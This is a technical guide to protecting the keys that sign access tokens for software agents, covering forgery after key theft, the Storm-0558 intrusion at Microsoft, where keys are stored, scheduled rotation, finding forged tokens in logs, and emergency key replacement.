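| Comparison with the issuer's records | No help, because the token is genuine | Survives | Survives if the intruder cannot add records | Survives if the intruder cannot add records |
| Counter per resource | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if the intruder cannot change its settings |
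| Server-side permissions | Survive | Survive if they do not depend on a name in the token | Same condition as for a copied key | Same condition, and the intruder must not be able to edit them |
| Network rules | Survive if the thief is outside the permitted network | Survive if the intruder is outside it | Often fail, because the intruder is already inside | Survive if the intruder is outside it |
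| Human approval | Survives | Survives if approvers' logins do not depend on the key | Same condition as for a copied key | Survives if approvers' logins do not depend on the list |
| What ends the access | Expiry or revocation | Every verifier drops the key | The company locks the intruder out and cancels the tokens they obtained | The company restores the list and verifiers delete their old copies |

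A signing service can check a token's quota and scope limits only if it receives the token's claims. It can then compare them with the agent's policy and reject any token that grants more than the policy allows. Some services receive only a hash of the token's text, so they cannot distinguish a quota of 600 from one of 60,000.

An intruder with ten minutes of access to the signing service could request a token for each of the next 365 days and store them all. A maximum token lifetime enforced at the gateway would not stop this, because each token is valid for only a few hours. The signing service can prevent it by refusing to sign any token whose issue time differs from the current time. Investigators can also compare the service's log with the issuer's records. If the issuer recorded 20 tokens that morning and the signing service recorded 385 signatures, someone else obtained the other 365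 tokens.

If an intruder adds a key to the list of trusted keys, replacing the company's own signing key doesn't stop the forged tokens, because they weren't signed with it. The company has to remove the intruder's key from the list. A gateway that caches the published list for five minutes may accept forged tokens for up to five minutes after the removal. A gateway with a fixed list in its own settings isn't affected by changes to the published list, but an intruder may be able to change those settings instead.

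### Limits that can survive outside the token

A limit can still hold after the signing key is exposed if neither its value nor the identity it applies to comes from the token. Suppose the company's agents together read at most 3,000 tickets an hour, and the ticket servers share a counter that stops all reading at 4,000 an hour. An intruder with the key cannot read more than that, whatever names and quotas the forged tokens contain. The intruder's requests count toward the same total, so the agents would also be blocked once it is reached, but their errors would alert the company.

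Such a counter needs a limit that suits the resource. Hwang reports that the regulator found Coupang using the same threshold for unusual traffic on pages with personal data as on ordinary product pages, so the company missed the surge. Limits per network address would probably not have helped much. The attacker used 2,313 addresses, and Coupang put the number of queries at around 140 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). That is about 60,000 queries per address, or fewer than 300 a day if spread evenly over seven months.

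The ticket server's own permissions can also limit the damage. If its records allow agent-17 only to read tickets, a forged scope does not change that. But the intruder can sign a token in the name of an administrator who may delete tickets. To prevent this, the server has to identify the caller in some other way, for example by looking up the machine's TLS certificate in its own register instead of comparing it with a fingerprint in the token. The company can also remove a permission entirely. If the account the gateway uses to reach the ticket database cannot delete anything, no token can cause a deletion.

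A firewall can refuse all connections to the gateway except those from the agents' own machines, so an intruder on any other machine can't use a forged token. The list of permitted machines has to come from the company's settings, because if the proxy reads it from the token, the intruder can forge the list too. The firewall doesn't help if the intruder controls a permitted machine, such as Agent-17's sandbox, which runs code that nobody has reviewed.

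Human approval works if the server waits for an employee to confirm each deletion and keeps the confirmation in its own records. If the confirmation is only a claim in the token, such as "approved": true, the intruder can forge it. The employee must see the actual operation, such as "delete ticket 8841", not just the agent's description of it. The employee's login must not depend on the exposed key, or the intruder could forge a token for the approval page and confirm their own request.

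None of these limits restores agent-17's original permission. If the only outside limit is a counter of 4,000, the intruder can still read 4,000 tickets an hour, including old tickets and internal notes that agent-17 doesn't need.

### Shared secrets and macaroon root keys

Every HS256 verifier holds the signing secret, so an intruder could steal it from any service that checks tokens, such as a ticket server. The service's backups and configuration files may also contain it. The safety of all the company's tokens therefore depends on its least protected verifier.

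Giving each verifier its own secret reduces the damage. An intruder on the European ticket server could forge tokens only for that server, whose tickets they may be able to read anyway. Agent-17 would need a separate token for each server, and the issuer would still hold both secrets.

An attacker can recover a weak shared secret without breaking into a server. Anyone who has one HS256 token can guess the secret on their own computer, checking each guess against the token's signature. Guessing can succeed quickly if the secret is a word or a short password, but it is infeasible if the secret is 32 random bytes.

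Macaroons have the same weakness. A thief with the root key K can calculate the first value, s0, for any identifier and so create a macaroon with no restrictions. The thief can also take reader-1's restricted macaroon, recalculate s0 from its identifier and leave out the host and time limits. The same method removes restrictions that require confirmation from another service.

Stealing a later value, such as reader-1's s2, is much less serious, because the thief gets only reader-1's restricted token. A service can also use a different random root key for each macaroon, so that a stolen key exposes only the tokens derived from it. This helps little if the thief copies a database that holds all the root keys.

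Biscuit avoids this problem, because its verifiers need only the issuer's public key.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations. Microsoft originally called the group Storm-0558 and has tracked it as Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, describes it as an espionage group with ties to China.

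Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as private Outlook.com mailboxes. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so, and its systems still accepted the key two years later. The group could therefore sign its own tokens instead of stealing a new one every few hours.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, because business accounts have separate keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business email. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the keys for both kinds of account at a common address. Programs that used this address had to check which keys were valid for which accounts. Microsoft documented this check, but the software library it provided verified only the signature.

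The mail system switched to the common address in 2022. Its developers assumed the library did the complete check, so they did not add their own. The mail system therefore accepted tokens signed by the consumer key in requests for business mailboxes.

The key and this error together gave the group access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group used that access selectively, reading the email of the 22 organizations and of 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

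#### How the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, a rule the team had written, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log of access to individual mailboxes, which Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

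This log was useful because it recorded activity in the mailboxes, and the group had to open those to read the email. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, later concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in it. Most victims did not have the log. Microsoft could switch it on for them after the discovery but could not recover entries for the preceding weeks.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or tokens or broken into devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because it suspected token theft. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the tokens had not come from its identity system and were signed with the 2016 key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends binding tokens to particular requests or sessions, partly because responders lost so much time investigating token theft, which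 binding would have let them rule out sooner. Binding alone would not have stopped a forger who could also choose which request or session a token was bound to.

The review's dates for Microsoft's response are slightly inconsistent, because its timeline says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery. The group soon tried to get back into the mailboxes by phishing, which suggests that its forged tokens no longer worked. Microsoft's own systems had also stopped signing with the key, so any further use of it had to be malicious, which helped Microsoft trace the group's activity. If the key had still been in normal use, investigators would have had to separate forged tokens from genuine ones.

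Location would have been an unreliable way to recognize the intruders, because they sometimes used servers near their targets, probably to make their connections look normal.

#### What remains unknown about the theft

In September 2023, Microsoft published the explanation it considered most probable. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and a copy of the program's memory, saved automatically during the crash, had mistakenly included the key. Employees had moved the copy to a less protected network, where the group could have found it through an engineer's account it had taken over.

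Microsoft corrected its explanation on 12 March 2024, saying it had found no crash record that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key leave the protected environment and that the group reached it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence for this in Microsoft's records. The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021, but nothing directly links that intrusion to the theft of the key.

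Microsoft realized soon after publication that its September account was wrong. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the account for customers until March 2024. Until then, customers could believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

By the end of the review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It still could not say how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only for Exchange Online, although the key could also have given access to other applications. The review did not establish whether the group had taken other keys.

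## Storing, rotating and replacing signing keys

Agent-17's issuer uses its signing key every time it makes a token, so the company has to keep the key where the issuer can use it but as few people and programs as possible can copy it. The company also needs a way to replace the key quickly, because it may never learn how an intruder obtained the key.

### Where to keep the key

The table lists the usual choices, from the weakest protection to the strongest:

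| Storage | What a thief needs to copy the key | What a thief needs to sign with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or a configuration file | Read access to the code, the server or a backup | The copy |
| Secrets manager | The issuer's login, or access to the issuer's memory | The copy |
| Managed key service | A flaw at the provider, or an export function if there is one | The issuer's login to the service |
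| Hardware module that never releases the key | A way to defeat the hardware | The issuer's login to the module |

A secrets manager stores passwords and keys in encrypted form and gives them to programs that log in. This keeps the signing key out of the code, but the issuer still holds the key in its own memory, where an intruder on the same server can copy it. A managed key service, usually run by a cloud provider, does the signing itself: the issuer sends the text, or a hash of it, and receives a signature. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that works the same way. Many managed services keep their keys in HSMs, so the two options often differ only in who runs the hardware. In Amazon's key service, for example, private signing keys never leave the HSM, according to the engineering blog post *Sign your own binaries with go-tool-base, part 7*.

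*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, covers US government systems. It requires a hardware security module (HSM) wherever a breach would do the most damage. Medium-risk systems may also use a protected component inside an ordinary server, or confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. Only low-risk systems may rely on software alone.

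An HSM protects only the copy of a signing key stored inside it. If an administrator creates the key on a laptop and imports it, a copy may remain on the laptop, so the company should create the key inside the HSM. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend encrypting any backup with another key that stays in hardware.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43 percent, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent. New secrets for AI services rose by 81 percent, to about 1.28 million. Commits written with AI assistants contained secrets about twice as often as usual, which is another reason to keep signing keys away from any agent that writes code.

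These totals combine many kinds of secret, so they don't show how many token-signing keys leaked. The figure for AI services counts credentials such as API keys. A leaked API key typically gives access to one account, and the owner can cancel it at the provider. A leaked signing key affects every agent and verifier.

Deleting a leaked secret from the code is not enough, because earlier versions of the file remain available. By 2026, owners had still not revoked 64 percent of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022, according to a summary of GitGuardian's report published by daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

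### A signing service with ceilings

Hardware stops copying, but an intruder who takes over agent-17's issuer can still have the module sign a token for 60,000 requests an hour. To prevent this, the company can put a small signing service in front of the module and give only this service a login to it. The issuer then has to send the complete claims, and the service compares them with fixed ceilings:

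```
top = ceilings[claims.sub], or refuse
refuse unless claims.aud == top.audience
refuse unless every scope in claims.scope is in top.scopes
refuse unless every host in claims.allowed_hosts is in top.hosts
refuse unless 0 < claims.max_requests_per_hour <= top.quota
refuse unless claims.iat is within 60 seconds of now
refuse unless claims.exp - claims.iat <= top.lifetime
sign, save the jti and the token's hash, return the token
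```

Agent-17's ceilings could be the scope "tickets:read", its two hosts, 1,000 requests an hour and a lifetime of five hours. Its policy allows only 600 requests an hour, so an administrator can raise the quota to as much as 1,000 without changing the ceiling. An intruder in the issuer can also request a token for 1,000, but can't get one for 60,000 or one that permits deletion. If all 40 of the company's agents have the same ceiling, the intruder can still reach 40,000 requests an hour by requesting tokens in all their names.

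The ceilings only work if the issuer cannot change them, because an intruder who controlled the issuer could otherwise raise them. They belong in the signing service's own settings, and changing them should require two people. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes a similar division for services that issue certificates. One component checks identity and policy and produces a signed authorization, and a separate component signs the certificate. The signing service becomes a target, but it is a much smaller program than the issuer and needs fewer changes.

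### Limits for each key at the gateway

If someone does copy the key, they can sign tokens without the signing service and its ceilings. The gateway therefore needs its own rule for what each key may sign. In this example, the company has three keys, all for issuer.example.com:

| Key | Audience | Scopes | Highest quota | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reading | gateway.example.com | tickets:read | 1,000 an hour | 5 hours |
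| Ticket deletion | gateway.example.com | tickets:delete | 1 request | 1 minute |
| Payroll | payroll.example.com | payroll:read | 100 an hour | 15 minutes |

Suppose an intruder copies the reading key and signs a token for "tickets:delete" with a quota of a million requests. The signature is valid, but the gateway rejects the token because that key isn't authorized to sign deletion tokens. The payroll service also rejects it. The intruder can still use the key to read tickets in any agent's name.

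The gateway has to read these limits from its own settings. If the published key set contained them, an intruder who could add a key to the set could also give that key generous limits. To avoid editing the settings at every rotation, the company can publish a separate key set for each purpose and, in the gateway's settings, assign limits to each set instead of each key. A new key then gets the same limits as the one it replaces, and a key added by an intruder is also held to the limits of its set.

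Test systems need their own keys, which production verifiers must not trust. A provider with many customers should also separate keys by customer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require each key to cover the smallest reasonable group, such as a single customer, and to be useless outside it. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, the attackers used a consumer key to open business mailboxes, where it should not have worked.

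Separate signing keys add little protection if they are in the same secrets manager behind the same login, because a thief who gets in can take them all. The key that signs deletion tokens should have a different login from the key that signs read tokens, and preferably a different signing service. API credentials should be stored separately from both. The setup guide from IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, puts signing keys and API credentials in separate secret stores. But each extra key needs its own rotation and its own entry in the gateway's settings, so agents with similar jobs don't each need their own key.

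### An ordinary rotation

Replacing keys on a schedule limits how long a thief can use a copy that nobody knows about. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend these maximum periods for signing with one key:

| System | Maximum period |
|---|---|
| Cloud service with keys shared between customers | 30 days |
| Cloud service with separate keys for each customer | 3 months |
| An organization's own system | 1 year |

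If an issuer replaces its signing key every 30 days and a thief copies the key at a random moment, the issuer will keep using that key for another 15 days on average. If the issuer replaces it once a year, the average is six months. Rotation does little against an intruder who still controls the issuer, because that intruder can use the next key as well.

Agent-17's company replaces its key every month. Suppose its longest-lived tokens last eight hours, and its gateways keep a copy of the key set for five minutes. On 1 November 2026, the rotation looks like this:

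| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | The issuer publishes the new public key, key-2026-11, next to key-2026-10 |
| 06:05 | The last old copy of the key set expires, so every gateway knows both keys |
| 06:10 | The issuer signs its last token with the old key and switches to the new one |
| 14:10 | The last token signed with the old key expires, and the issuer removes that key from the set |
| 14:15 | The last cached copy of the old key expires |

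Gateways therefore trust the old key for up to eight hours and five minutes after its last signature:

```
end of trust = last signature + longest token lifetime + cache time
```

With 15-minute tokens it would be 20 minutes. If the issuer switched at 06:01, gateways with an older copy of the key set would refuse new tokens unless they fetched the set again. If the issuer removed the old key at 06:10, tokens with hours left would stop working within five minutes.

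These times depend on every gateway following the five-minute rule. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on credentials for software, warns that some gateways keep keys longer than their documentation says. Before the company switches keys, it can check the key server's log for each gateway's latest download.

Only the public key must stay available until 14:10. The issuer has no use for the old private key after 06:10, so the company can destroy it as soon as the new one is working reliably. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require destroying every copy, including those in backups. They also suggest watching for tokens that refer to a retired key, which indicate either a misconfigured system or an attempted forgery.

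Software support for automatic rotation varies. Duende Software's *Signing Key Management And Rotation In IdentityServer* documents an automatic mode for its issuer software. Łaskawiec (2026) pointed out to Keycloak's developers, in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, that automatic rotation was still on their list of open requests in January 2026. Amazon's key service doesn't rotate signing keys automatically either, so its customers have to create the new key and schedule the rotation steps themselves.

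### Finding forged tokens in the logs

A scheduled rotation ends a forger's access eventually, but a company that finds forged tokens by comparing its gateways' logs with the issuer's records can act the same day. Both have to contain each token's jti and hash, which are safe to store because nobody can use them as a token. On the morning of 7 October, a comparison might show:

| First use | Agent named | jti | Issuer's record | Conclusion |
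|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | agent-17 | tok-5f21 | Same jti and hash | No sign of forgery |
| 09:31 | agent-17 | tok-c083 | None | Forged, unless the record is missing |
| 09:34 | agent-22 | tok-5f21 | Same jti, different hash | Forged, with a copied identifier |
| 09:40 | agent-09 | tok-6b10 | Same jti and hash | No sign of forgery |

The last row may be misleading, because the records would also match if an intruder had stolen that token from agent-09, or had taken over the issuer and requested it.

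The comparison also misses forged tokens used at any service that does not send its log, such as a partner's server that trusts the same key. The issuer's records do not include the narrower tokens that holders derive from a macaroon or a Biscuit, so the company would have to look up the original token instead.

The key may have been stolen before the first suspicious log entry, so investigators should compare logs back to the day the company created the key. This requires the company to keep logs for at least that long. Microsoft's standard is to keep security logs for at least two years, which is longer than any of the key periods in the NIST draft.

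### An emergency replacement at 10:00

Suppose the company confirms at 10:00 that someone has copied key-2026-10. It can't keep the old key in use for another eight hours, as in an ordinary rotation. It has to do the following:

1. Secure the signer. The company stops all signing, changes the issuer's login to the signing service and shuts the intruder out. It then creates a new key on a system that the intruder has not reached. If it skips this step, the intruder may obtain the new key too.
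2. Withdraw the old key. The issuer removes it from the published key set at 10:00, without waiting until the new key is ready.
3. Clear the caches. The company makes every gateway delete its copy of the key set and download a new one. Without this step, gateways may trust the old key until 10:05.
4. Reissue valid tokens. Each agent identifies itself to the issuer again and receives a token signed with the new key. The issuer must not accept an old token as proof of identity, because the intruder could exchange a forged token for a genuine one.
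5. End whatever the intruder created with forged tokens. This includes login sessions, refresh tokens, API keys, accounts and newly registered agents.

If the gateway limits the old key to 1,000 requests an hour for each of 40 agents, the intruder can make about 3,300 more requests in the five minutes before 10:05 at an even rate, and up to 40,000 if nothing prevents bursts. Clearing the gateways' caches may not be enough if a web cache between them and the issuer still returns the old key set, so the company must clear that cache too. It can also send every gateway a list of blocked keys, identified by their public key fingerprints. A gateway that checks this list refuses the old key even if it receives an old copy of the key set.

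Some verifiers don't download the key set because someone pasted the public key into their settings. They will keep trusting the old key until an administrator changes those settings. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an inventory that records each key's purpose, the places that use and store it, and its expected lifetime. Without one, the company has to search for these verifiers during an emergency.

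The fifth step takes the longest. Suppose the intruder used a forged administrator token at 09:35 to register a new agent called backup-3. That agent has its own credentials, so the issuer would give it a valid token at 10:10, signed with the new key. The company has to find every forged token in the logs and reverse the changes made with it. If the logs are incomplete, the company should review every account created and every permission granted since the earliest possible date of the theft.

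### What breaks for legitimate agents

Agent-17's token was due to expire at 13:00, but its next request after 10:00 fails with status 401. If its program then requests a new token, the interruption may last only a few seconds once the new key is ready. If it renews only when the old token is about to expire, the agent's requests keep failing until someone restarts it. A long-running script that copied the token when it started has the same problem.

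Many agents will request new tokens at once. A thousand agents with 15-minute tokens normally make about 83 renewals a minute. If each sends ten requests a minute, all will discover within about six seconds that their tokens no longer work, and the issuer will receive a thousand renewals in that time instead of about eight. The agents' programs can avoid this by waiting a random time of up to a minute before renewing, which reduces the load to about 17 renewals a second.

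Sub-agents have to wait longer for new tokens. If reader-1 received its token in an exchange, agent-17 must first get a new token and then request another for reader-1. Agent-17 may also have no quota left, because the intruder's requests were counted under its name. The company should reset the count once it has blocked the old key.

Unfinished work is a bigger problem than the interruption itself. If agent-17 posts a reply to a customer but fails before recording the reply, it may post it again when it resumes. Its program should check the ticket before repeating any action that changes data.

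A company whose gateway checks every token against the issuer's records before forwarding a request can replace an exposed key without interrupting its agents. Until the old tokens expire, the gateway accepts the old key only for tokens in those records, so Agent-17 can keep working while forged tokens fail. This is safe only if the company is certain that the intruder couldn't add records or request tokens from the issuer, and it is rarely certain of that in the first hour. For reading tickets, a short interruption is the better choice.

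### What Microsoft says it changed

After the Storm-0558 intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft for not rotating its consumer keys automatically. In September 2024, TechTarget reported Microsoft's announcement that its consumer and business identity services now created, stored and automatically rotated their access-token keys in a managed HSM service. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) added that the company had moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines with confidential computing and was moving the business service too.

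Later updates give some figures, including those from Microsoft for November 2025 and from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) for July 2026:

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business signing machines on confidential computing | Migration under way | About 95% | No figure |
| Business tokens within Microsoft that its standard software checks | 90% | More than 94% | No figure |
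| Isolation of credentials between separate environments | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |

In November, Microsoft also reported that it had divided up many types of signing key so that each key covers less. It had introduced stateful checks, which compare tokens with stored records, and reported "high coverage for critical tokens" without giving a percentage. Microsoft expects these checks to help it detect forged tokens.

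The changes address the known failures of 2023. Automatic rotation would have retired the 2016 key years earlier, and hardware storage makes it harder for a key to leave the protected environment. Standard checking software and narrower keys reduce the chance that a consumer key will open business email again. But all the figures come from Microsoft, and the share of tokens covered is hard to interpret. One mail system with an incomplete check was enough for the 2023 breach, and the remaining 6 percent of tokens could be checked by an unknown number of similar systems. Microsoft also doesn't state in its progress summaries how often it replaces its keys, so outsiders can't calculate how long a stolen one would work.

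### Rehearsing the replacement

A company can find out whether its own replacement works by practising it, first in a test system and then in production at a quiet hour. Before the rehearsal, it gets two tokens from the issuer that permit only reading a single test ticket and remain valid for an hour. It deletes the issuer's record of one of them, so the comparison of logs should report that token as forged. The company then carries out the emergency steps and checks these results:

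| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the token without a record | An alarm | The comparison does not run or does not cover that service |
| Send the other token to every gateway and ticket server after the caches are clear | Status 401 from all of them | A key in a server's settings, or a cache that nobody knew about |
| Repeat the replacement without clearing caches | Status 401 everywhere after five minutes | A gateway that keeps keys too long |
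| Ask the issuer to exchange the old token for a new one | Refusal | The issuer still trusts the old key |
| Count the agents that are working again after five minutes | All of them | Programs that don't renew after status 401 |
| Restore a gateway from last week's backup | It refuses the old key | The backup brings back the old key set |

NHI Mgmt Group recommends testing caches, token lifetimes and fallback behaviour together, because each may work alone but fail in combination. To test the fallback, the company can block one gateway's access to the key set during the rehearsal. Many gateways keep using their last copy of the key set when a download fails, so agents can work through a short fault. But if the copy has no maximum age, the gateway will accept tokens signed with the withdrawn key for as long as the fault lasts, and an intruder may be able to cause the fault. A 15-minute limit,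 after which the gateway refuses all tokens, would prevent this. During the rehearsal, the blocked gateway must reject the old test token by 10:15.
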